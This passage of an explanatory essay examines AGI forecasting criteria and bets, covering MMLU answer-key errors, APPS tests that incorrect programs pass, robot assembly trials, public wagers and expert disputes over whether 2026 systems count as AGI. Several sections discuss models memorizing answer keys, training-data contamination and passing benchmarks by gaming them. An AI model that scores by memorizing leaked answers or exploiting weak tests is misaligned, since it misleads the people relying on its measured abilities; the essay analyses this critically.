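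The easiest way for a model to reach 75% in Virology would be to memorize the answer key, including its errors. Gema and colleagues found that models did as well or better on the faulty questions in Professional Law and Formal Logic as on the sound ones, which they interpret as possible evidence of memorization. When a key has enough errors, a high minimum score rewards models that saw the test answers in training, so dropping the minimum improved the forecasting question.

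MMLU's faulty questions also limit the average score. A model that got every sound question right and every faulty one wrong would score about 93.5%, which is almost exactly what the best models score. MMLU is therefore no longer useful for distinguishing between them. A model that misses every faulty question can lose only three or four more points on sound ones and still reach Barnett's 90%.

### How a wrong program passes

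APPS, which Hendrycks, Steven Basart and others introduced in 2021, divides its problems into introductory, interview and competition levels. Barnett chose the interview level, with exercises like those a company might set a job applicant, and required 90% "top-1 strict accuracy". "Top-1" means the model submits one program per problem, instead of writing many and keeping the best. "Strict" means the program must produce the right output for every test input.

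A program can pass every test and still be incorrect. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and a model writes a program that checks only whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides it. The program is right about every number up to 120 but misclassifies 121, which is 11 × 11, as prime. If the test inputs stop at 100, the program passes. A program that is right on 95% of possible inputs will pass twenty randomly chosen tests about 36% of the time. A program can also be correct but far too slow, which small test inputs would not reveal.

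Tests can also fail a correct program, for example when a problem has several valid answers and the test accepts only one. Because loose tests inflate a score and rigid tests lower it, a score of 90% does not mean that 90% of the programs work. If more than a tenth of the interview problems had tests that reject correct programs, no system could meet the criterion without cheating, just as with the minimum score for Virology.

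The available scores are old. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, treats 30% on the interview problems as a future milestone. Ånestrand's post gives GPT-4 a score of 22% on APPS, without specifying the difficulty level, and notes that most of the best models had not been tested on it. He guessed that o3 would exceed 50%, because it had solved 71.7% of a set of real software repair tasks, compared with 22.4% for GPT-4.

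Other tests suggest that models improved quickly after GPT-4. In simulated contests on the programming site Codeforces, OpenAI placed GPT-4o in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. These contests allowed ten submissions per problem, but Barnett allows only one. According to *hurtling through 2026*, by early March of that year AI systems had clearly exceeded its author's forecast for the length of software task they could complete half the time. Interview exercises are much shorter than the tasks in such forecasts.

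A strong model can score below 90% even on an easy test. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, *simple-evals* lists 99.3% for o4-mini but only 88.4% for o3, which is otherwise the stronger model. A leading 2026 model could therefore miss 90% on APPS for reasons that have little to do with programming skill. The criterion is probably achievable, but the scores cited in these discussions are far below it.

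### Building the car

Only one of the two questions' eight criteria, the robotics one, involves the physical world. The system must follow the kit's instructions on its own, although its makers may equip it with suitable arms and hands. One successful build or a "sufficiently similar" demonstration is enough.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July 2026, tested how well language models control robots but did not include an assembly task. The closest test used a simulated arm, fixed in place in a kitchen, with instructions such as putting the plate on the stove. The model chose each movement of the gripper, then received new pictures of the scene and force-sensor readings, but not the positions of the objects. The simulation paused while it chose the next movement.

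The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of these tasks, and several models completed none. Newer models got further before failing. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more likely than earlier versions to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. But the models failed at least 94% of the time at putting a plate on a stove, which is about as hard as one easy step in building a model car.

The language models did much better when they supervised a second neural network, already trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The language model then had to detect when a proposed movement would fail and correct it. Most of the improvement came from the second network, since the pair did worse than that network did alone. The strongest language models helped only on tasks that the second network could not do alone.

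It is unclear whether this arrangement counts as one system. The language model could report on its progress and identify the parts, as the "unified" clause requires, but it could not move the arm well, and the other network could not take an exam. The language model could be compared to a person who builds a car with a power screwdriver, though this network, unlike a screwdriver, decides how to move the hand. If a company used this arrangement to meet the criterion, a resolution committee could reasonably accept or reject it.

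A long build is also much harder than any single step in it. Suppose the kit takes 200 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the car. A robot that succeeds at 90% of steps would almost never finish a car, and one that succeeds at 99% would finish about 13% of its cars. Because Barnett accepts a single demonstration, the second robot's makers could try ten times and have a 76% chance of finishing at least one car. Real robots can often correct a mistake, so this arithmetic is too pessimistic, but a success rate of 5.5% per step is still far too low. On this evidence, the criterion is clearly unmet.

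### Which tests hold back the date?

In February 2025 Ånestrand named robotics and APPS, a programming test, as the two criteria furthest from being met. Robotics is still among the furthest, but APPS probably isn't. A leading developer could settle whether the APPS criterion has been met by running the test in an afternoon, or by stating credibly that its model would pass.

The Turing test is a larger obstacle, since somebody has to recruit judges, prepare a model that can pretend to be a person using a voice and a camera, and persuade the administrators that the test was fair. Doing this would cost little compared with training a model. The car requirement would remain, and no company's statement about it would be credible until its system had done something similar with real parts.

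Unlike the Atari game, assembly is commercially useful, so companies have good reason to get better at it. They have less reason to build a system that can also answer law exams and impersonate a human. A factory robot that repeats a programmed sequence would not qualify, because the system must work from instructions written for people. The date therefore depends on when general-purpose models can control robot hands well, either directly or through a network that the committee accepts as part of the same system.

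### Too strict and too loose

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the definition as too strict because robotics lags behind, so an AI might do remote jobs or help with scientific research long before it could build the car. The review also calls the definition too loose because none of the four tests measures whether a system can pursue a goal over a long period or have a new scientific insight. A system could therefore pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

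The two complaints are compatible. The first is that AGI might arrive while the question stays open, and the second is that the question might resolve without AGI.

Whether the car-assembly requirement makes the question too strict depends on what the reader wants to know. If the worry is AI automating research, a robot's trouble with small parts is irrelevant, and waiting for it to improve could delay the resolution by years. But leaving out physical work would be a serious omission for a reader who wants to know when machines can do most of what people do. The requirement is also harder to pass by memorization, because a model can memorize an exam or a leaked answer key but can't assemble a car just by memorizing the instructions.

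The second complaint is a little overstated. A large kit takes a person many hours to build, and the builder has to do the steps in order and fix early mistakes before they spoil later work, though the builder follows someone else's plan. The tests do leave out scientific insight. Another gap, mentioned in Manifold's market on whether the question is too weak, is that a rigid model that can't create new abilities for itself might still count.

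These omissions have mattered less than 80,000 Hours feared, because AI systems gained some of the missing abilities before robots could build the car. *hurtling through 2026* describes AI proving dozens of obscure theorems in a short period. Its author had predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. For a time the author thought this prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look the case was more ambiguous. Whichever general-purpose system finally builds the car will probably already be able to do long software projects and original mathematics, unless a company put it together specifically to pass the four tests.

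The strictness is therefore the more serious fault. The model-car requirement could keep the question open long after AI systems can do most office work and much research, and forecasters who follow the wording closely are now mostly predicting progress in robotics.

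## What happened when people bet on benchmark milestones?

In April 2022, less than two years after he posted the harder AGI question, Barnett offered to bet that AI would make slow progress on a list of similar tests. His partner was Tamay Besiroglu, also an AI researcher. They were answering an online post that gave AI a better than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The post urged leaders of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". (A person's timelines are the dates by which they expect AGI or something like it.)

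### Seven milestones

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu staked up to $1,000 at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by 1 January 2026. People betting against them could choose a deadline of 1 January 2030 instead, but had to stake three dollars for each dollar the pair staked.

| Milestone | What it required |
|---|---|
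| MMLU exam questions | More than 80% in every subject |
| A very large training run | More than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices, to train one model |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | More than 90%, without a calculator or computer code |
| APPS programming problems, competition level | More than 80% solved at the first attempt |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal, on problems absent from the training data |
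| A robot that empties a dishwasher and puts the dishes away | No more than 120% of a person's time, with errors in under 1% of tests |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

The detailed terms were stricter than these summaries. A video of the robot would not count unless it included the robot's failure rate. Tesla itself had to publish error rates that included the mistakes a human driver had stepped in to prevent. Barnett and Besiroglu would also ignore test scores from any system trained on the test questions.

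Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on 2030. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

A list of seven milestones is riskier to bet against than any one of them. If each had an independent 25% chance of falling by the deadline, the chance that no more than one fell would be

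0.75⁷ + 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 44%,

so somebody who thought every single milestone unlikely should still have refused even odds. The calculation is less discouraging if the milestones tend to fall together, since then the bad luck is concentrated in fewer of the possible futures.

### Why Barnett changed his mind

MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions that require written rather than multiple-choice answers. Before the bet, the best published score was 6.9%. In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that got more than half of the problems right. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to about 50% on the 2026 bet and 25% on the 2030 bet, so he no longer expected to profit from either.

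Barnett downloaded and read the MATH dataset only after offering the bet. Many of the problems required only putting numbers into a formula, and Wolfram Alpha could already solve some of them. He concluded mainly that the dataset "turned out to be surprisingly easy", and he brought forward his median date for AGI by only a few years. One of the people betting against him replied that existing models must have had much of this ability all along, which was a reason to expect AGI sooner, and offered to replace MATH with something closer to what Barnett had imagined. Barnett declined, saying that he knew of no other good dataset and had been too careless the first time.

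In November 2022 he went through all seven milestones and found fault with six:

- On MMLU, he had believed that guessing would yield 20%, when it yields 25%, and scores were rising fast enough to pass 90% within a few years.
- The computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months. Three and a half more years of that would multiply it by 128, enough to lose him the milestone easily.
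- He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems were routine.
- DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, its programming system, had shown that incorrect programs could pass all the APPS tests.
- He had relied on a forecaster who may have exaggerated how hard it is to win Olympiad gold.
- He had wanted the driving milestone to represent human ability, but most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives.

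Barnett still thought he had been right about the dishwasher, but he may have been too hard on himself about the driving. A "major mistake" included anything that would have grossly violated a traffic law without intervention, and many people grossly violate traffic laws more than once in 100,000 miles.

In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said he had erred because his timelines were too long and because he had not noticed that he would lose the bet if past trends simply continued. At one point, traders on that market gave the pair an 8% chance of winning.

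People began to claim victory when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One commenter declared the MMLU milestone met because GPT-4 averaged 86%, but Barnett pointed out that the terms required more than 80% in every subject. Another commenter suggested that a £900 million supercomputer planned by the British government would satisfy the computing milestone. Barnett replied that the terms counted the cost of training one model, not the price of the machine. He added that he did not look forward to years of such arguments, and on 16 March he conceded both bets and paid. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if progress turned out to be slow.

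### Which milestones had fallen by January 2026

When Barnett conceded, AI had probably not reached any of the seven milestones. His concession was a forecast that he would lose, and it proved correct by the narrowest possible margin.

The mathematics milestones decided the outcome. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 94.8% on MATH. The terms prohibited training on the test problems, but some may have been in the training data. One commenter cited a paper in which models did worse when researchers altered the problems, and another replied that changing the numbers can also make a problem harder. Memorization probably doesn't explain the result, because by the following summer models could solve new problems much harder than most of those in MATH.

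An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Three former medallists hired to mark its proofs had to agree on every score. The contest officially recognised Google's result, which Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

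Barnett and Besiroglu had borrowed their Olympiad rules from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had made a prediction about the same event. Christiano explained on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the test was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. A trader on the same market reported that Christiano would accept proofs in ordinary language, which both systems used, as well as computer-checkable proofs.

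Errors in the Virology answer key probably made the MMLU milestone impossible to reach honestly. The other four had probably not been met either, at least on public evidence. Companies rarely disclose the cost of a single training run, few developers still published APPS scores, Tesla had no reason to release the figures that the terms demanded, and the dishwasher robot would have needed a long series of measured trials. By this count two milestones had been met, which was enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose the bet.

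### Was the loss evidence that AGI was near?

Some readers of the original offer thought that Barnett and Besiroglu had conceded the argument, because betting at even odds on 2026 seemed to imply that AI had a good chance of reaching very impressive milestones within four years. Barnett disagreed because he expected AI to pass all these tests "well before" it reached AGI. He argued that AI systems had been excelling at benchmarks since 2012, and that researchers had responded to each success by inventing a harder test. He saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He had chosen benchmarks because people who expected AI to take off suddenly, with no economic warning, could still agree to bet on them.

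One commenter replied that solving any of the seven tasks without gaming the test, only 14 years after neural networks began their rise, would be significant evidence that AGI was not many years away. After the concession, another argued that the bet had tested the short-timelines view and the view had survived, so Barnett should now accept that dangerous AI might arrive between 2025 and 2029. Barnett answered that people mean very different things by AGI, and that he forecast a separate date for each meaning.

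Both sides can be partly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives short timelines a 30% chance and thinks the probability of two or more milestones being met by the deadline is 95% if timelines are short and 50% if they are long. If the milestones are met, Bayes' rule raises the 30% to 45%. If they aren't, it drops to 4%. The bet could therefore have nearly refuted short timelines but could not have confirmed them. Now suppose the forecaster reads the tests, finds them easy, and raises the 50% to 90%. Meeting the milestones would then raise the 30% only to 31%.

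Barnett's defence depends on that last step, and it works better for MATH than for the Olympiad, because nobody could say that half of the Olympiad's problems were routine. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 below 8%, while the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The gold medal surprised both, so it is stronger evidence than the MATH result that AI was advancing faster than expected. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) cautions that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve. But several systems got perfect scores a year later, which rules out a lucky choice of problems as the main explanation.

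The small number of takers was poor evidence in the other direction. Anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could consistently refuse a bet that was favorable only to people more than 50% or 75% confident in the milestones. And people who expect AI to end or transform the world have little use for winnings that arrive afterwards.

### Caplan's midterms

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had won all of his previous public bets, more than 20 in total, mostly by betting against dramatic predictions. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies were greatly oversold. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics exam, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. Barnett, now on the optimistic side, challenged him. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett wins if an AI of his choice gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January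 2029. Each side staked $500. Caplan marks the exams as he would a student's, and another economist hears any appeal.

GPT-4 took the same exam two months later. Barnett tried to copy Caplan's strict marking and gave its answers 66 points in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that Caplan gave a separate attempt 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. An A started at 60, so GPT-4 could get one despite bad mistakes, such as failing to see that if licensing reduces the supply of car mechanics, their wages should rise.

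Caplan suspected at first that his own blog post, which contained the model answers, was in GPT-4's training data. He checked by giving GPT-4 the first exam from a new course. Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the best result in the class. This is a much better test for contamination than searching the training data, because the questions had never been online.

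Caplan admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me" but did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Before GPT-4, he had expected AI to get As and Bs in equal numbers by 2029. A model with an even chance of an A on each exam would get at least five As on six exams only 11% of the time, so his bet had looked safe. His revised odds imply a model that gets an A on about nine exams out of ten.

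In a 2023 Guardian interview, *This economist won every bet he made on the future*, Caplan said that the economic effects of AI would be much bigger and come sooner than he had thought. But he had expected very little, so the effects could be ten times what he had expected and "still not be huge". He has since made larger bets on that view. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he stakes $2,000 against Barnett's $500, both invested in shares, that the world economy will not grow by more than 30% in any single year before 2043. He expects shortages, slow distribution and, above all, regulators to hold AI back. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he stakes $5,000 against $1,000 that by the end of 2044 annual world output will neither reach four times its 2024 level nor fall to half of it.

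Caplan had lost, or nearly lost, an argument about exams but kept his opinion about the economy, much as Barnett had. It is reasonable to hold both views. A reader of Caplan's blog had remarked that passing exams is not economically useful, and that a bet on writing advertisements would have been more informative.

Other people have since bet on economic growth instead of test results. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is about whether US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't, so MacAskill's side needs a 20% chance of winning to break even on average. Government statistics will settle the bet, so no AI company can win it by training a model on test questions. The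 disadvantage is that AI could reach a broadly human level years before growth reached 15%.

### Judging a test by its reputation

Barnett explained that he misjudged MATH because he had relied on what other people, including the dataset's creators, said about its difficulty. The sample problems he had seen were ones that bloggers had picked because they were hard. The old record of 6.9% seemed to confirm that MATH was difficult, but it was low mostly because it came from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nobody had trained a larger model on the problems in the same way.

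Many people who knew more than Barnett also underestimated progress. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict the best scores on MATH and MMLU over the next four years. He recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* that after one year, the scores had reached levels the forecasters had considered very unlikely. He and the experts he talked to had underestimated progress too. One of his doctoral students, Alexander Wei, predicted 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By that month, Wei was working at OpenAI, and he announced the Olympiad gold.

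Christiano doubled his estimate of the chance of an AI gold after studying the test. He had competed at the Olympiad in 2008, and his first estimate was below 4%. He then looked up recent problems and the scores needed for a medal. He noticed that some problems are nearly mechanical, that contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six, and that an AI would have four yearly attempts. Daniel Paleka, who had recently served on the jury of a harder competition, thought the new estimate was still too low. He pointed out that a program could probably already solve most of the geometry problems, and that the five easiest problems in 2015 all happened to suit machines.

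The people who expected rapid progress hadn't read the tests either. Barnett was surprised that so few of them accepted his bet, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that the terms were bad for him. A commenter wondered whether they really believed what they said, and Barnett replied that few people had realized how weak some of the tests were. Soon after he made the offer, another commenter asked for the current best score on each test, how that score had changed over time, and how well humans did. Those three facts would have exposed most of the errors that Barnett found seven months later.

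Some people made wrong predictions despite knowing the details. A robotics specialist went through the list item by item and predicted that neither mathematics milestone would be met by 2030. At the other extreme, one commenter expected all seven milestones to be met by 2024, including the dishwasher one.

Besiroglu's next bet shows that even an expert on the test can misjudge it. In March 2025 he wagered $250 against $750 from Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that by 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers on its own good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal. Litt was to judge the quality. He conceded in August 2026, although no such paper yet existed, because he expected one very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt says he had assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could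 write any of them, as he would of a person. Instead, the systems did excellent work in a small part of mathematics, where their enormous knowledge made up for lacking skills that a human author would need.

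## Why did most observers say these systems were not AGI?

Most researchers accept the test results but deny that the systems are AGI. Litt takes a similar view of AI mathematicians, saying that they do excellent work but lack skills a human author would need.

### What people said between 2023 and 2026

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder. These respondents presumably didn't think existing systems were already AGI. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed LEAP, its panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. Lee reports that their median date for AGI was 2050.

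The institute, though, defines AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times what a person costs. A system as good as an ordinary accountant, lawyer and programmer would fall well short. Neither survey asked whether AGI exists, and both came before GPT-6 Astra, so they don't measure how many experts would now say it doesn't.

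Experts also disagree about whether scientists will reach a consensus by 2040 that AGI has arrived. When Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, canvassed experts, 45% thought this was likely and 49% thought it unlikely.

Most surveys of the public have not asked whether AI systems are AGI. YouGov (2026) found in June that 56% of American workers thought AI could not do other people's jobs as well as those people do, while 29% thought it could. Yet in another YouGov poll, slightly more Americans said AI thinks better than humans than said it thinks worse. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) reports that in 2023, one in five American adults believed some AI systems were sentient. Sentience is different from being able to do most things, but this result suggests that part of the public would have accepted quite early that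 AGI existed.

Company leaders have been much less consistent. In September 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that AGI had been "achieved internally", perhaps as a joke, and took it back within hours. He later said that AGI "kind of went whooshing by", a remark quoted in Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, and in 2026 he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". After the release of Astra, Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?").

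TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang's statement was his second of the kind in 2026. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) notes that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune (2025) that companies talk this way because their large investments have to pay off. That is a reason to discount the announcements, though it doesn't show that they are false.

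Independent researchers mostly rejected the claims about Astra. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, did not accept the claim either, but because AGI has no stable definition to judge it by. Her reason counts equally against saying confidently that Astra is not AGI.

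At the end of 2026, most researchers outside the companies that build these systems still seem to think the systems are not AGI. Some of the people who build them now disagree, and the evidence for the majority view has changed a good deal since 2023.

### What the systems still lacked

Astra can work on its own for a long time, but not dependably. 虎嗅网 puts its unaided working time at about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, and at 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. Few employers would accept even the higher rate. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures for Astra, which include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra scored much lower on tests of practical work, with 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without human scores on the same tasks, it is hard to say how far below a competent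 worker this is.

AI systems also made mistakes of ordinary judgement outside the laboratory. An AI running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly, and lost $62,000 in four months. Most of those months came before the release of Astra, and many new shops run by people also lose money.

The most serious gap may be that these systems don't learn on the job. Astra invented its own shorthand to keep track of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, then lost it when the task ended. A person would still have remembered it the next day. Developers make up for this by giving the model long records of earlier work, which helps with tasks that take hours but becomes expensive and unreliable over weeks. Most jobs take months to learn, so a system that starts afresh each time can be a poor employee even if its work on any given day is brilliant.

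Astra's results also depend on its setup. Its score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between two harnesses. It did worse with the plainer one, which ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should be able to use to solve the puzzles. But people also do better with good notes, so this is a weaker objection than the gap in learning.

Physical skill is the clearest weakness. The best language model in Anthropic's 2026 test completed about one in twenty simple tasks with a simulated robot arm. This counts against AGI mainly under definitions that include manual skill, as Barnett's did in 2020. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, and people do not generally think a paralysed person lacks general intelligence.

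### The case that AGI had arrived

The best-known early argument that AGI had arrived was *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in October 2023 by the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. They held that the language models of the time already had the most important parts of AGI. They admitted that the models invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, but thought that people would recognize them decades later as the first true examples of AGI. Norvig compared them to ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1945, and to the first powered flight at Kitty Hawk. In a post reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig*, he wrote that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived".

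Their argument relies on separating how many things a system can do from how well it does them. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), from Google DeepMind, draws the same distinction. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Agüera y Arcas told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were clumsy but general. He thinks generality came with language, because a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world to predict the next word of any text. It can then attempt tasks nobody trained it for.

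This argument is persuasive about breadth, but it sets a rather low bar for AGI, because a system that attempts everything and does most of it badly would qualify. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

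In April 2025, just after the economist Tyler Cowen declared OpenAI's new o3 model to be AGI, Ethan Mollick wrote that he didn't know whether it was. He proposed calling it "Jagged AGI", superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others (quoted in Willison 2025). His *On Jagged AGI* describes giving o3 one vague request about a cheese shop and getting slogans, a logo, a marketing plan, a financial plan and a mock-up website within a couple of minutes. The same model failed a simple variation on a familiar riddle about a surgeon, because the original was in its training data.

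Mollick's label describes the systems well and explains why both camps find plenty of examples. It doesn't settle whether the systems are AGI, because a person who requires reliability will deny that a jagged system is general.

The boldest argument that AI already had human-level intelligence appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes that humans have general intelligence and asks critics to hold machines to the standard they would apply to a person. It argues that general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal expertise, because no human is expert in everything and humans differ in what they can do. Its evidence includes GPT-4.5's 73% in the conversation test, the Olympiad gold medals, theorems that models helped mathematicians prove, and scientific hypotheses that later experiments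 confirmed. Briefly reprints part of this evidence under the same title.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that benchmarks test specific abilities under controlled conditions, so success on them does not entail general intelligence. This is true, but Chen and colleagues argue from the variety of the successes, so no single success has to entail it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, makes the stronger objection that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same. A reader can accept that Astra has general intelligence to some degree and still deny that it meets a definition of AGI that refers to most jobs or most experts.

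### A score out of one hundred

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to replace this dispute with a measurement in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. Their measure covers ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and finding which scores rise and fall together.

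| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into smaller ones. For storing new memories, for example, a model can earn four points for linking things together, such as a user and their preferences, three for remembering the gist of a story or film, and three for exact recall. A grader sets tasks of each kind, using the best tests available, and awards the points by hand. There is no fixed set of questions, so no answer key can leak, and graders can reword a question if they suspect that a model has seen it.

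Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities one by one, whereas Aguirre's question assumes that a good exam result indicates many other abilities. Their results show that separate tests are necessary, because GPT-4 had extensive knowledge but no capacity for reasoning about new problems, a combination that would be extremely unusual in a person.

The standard in "A Definition of AGI" is also higher than it looks. GPT-4 beat most students on SAT mathematics but earned only four of the paper's ten points for mathematics, with none for geometry or calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered every dimension, which is more than a college degree implies. They deliberately left out physical skill, and they don't offer the score as a forecast of which jobs AI will take.

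Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their weights are open to dispute. Speed counts for as much as reasoning, which few people would defend, though dropping it would raise GPT-5 only from 57% to 60%. Adding the ten scores together is a bigger problem, because a system could reach 90% with a zero for storing memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a kind of amnesia. If the scores were multiplied instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

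Graders can also disagree or grade different versions of a system. The table gives GPT-4 zero for vision, although OpenAI had already tested a version that could see the figures in SAT questions. Such details matter more now that forecasters use the score in their questions. The scores date from October 2025, eleven months before Astra, whose results on unfamiliar puzzles suggest that the reasoning score would be higher today. The zero for memory, however, is consistent with Astra's discarded shorthand.

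### Why a failure tells more than a pass

The makers of ARC-AGI choose puzzles that are easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private set, and that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task in its successor. Lukas Donkers, who designed games for ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that top scores on the test would not mean we had AGI, but that it was telling that AI had not yet solved it.

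A short calculation shows why he could say both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer gives a new system a 20% chance of having general ability. Nearly every adult passes the test, so a general system would pass it 98% of the time. A narrow system, specially trained or lucky in its training data, passes 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system that passes is general is

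(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 38%.

If it fails, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.8%.

A pass therefore raises the observer's estimate from 20% to 38%, and a failure lowers it to nearly zero. The new estimate depends on both pass rates, as the table shows.

| Chance that a general system passes | Chance that a narrow system passes | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
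|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 98% | 5% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 40% | 38% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 40% | 33% | 7.7% |

In the top row, narrow systems hardly ever pass, so a pass is strong evidence that a system is general. Levesque believed roughly this about Winograd schemas when he proposed them as a test. When language models solved many of them through word associations, the test moved to the middle row. The bottom row is for an unfair test, which a general system might fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a safety rule that makes it refuse a judge's question or software that deletes its notes. A failure is then much weaker evidence that a system is not general.

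Passes also add up. With the middle row's numbers, four independent passes raise the estimate from 20% to 90%. Chen and colleagues rely on this kind of reasoning. But failing an equally easy fifth test lowers the estimate to 23%. The passes are also probably not independent, because the same enormous body of text helps a model with exams, pronouns and conversation, so four passes probably justify an estimate below 90%.

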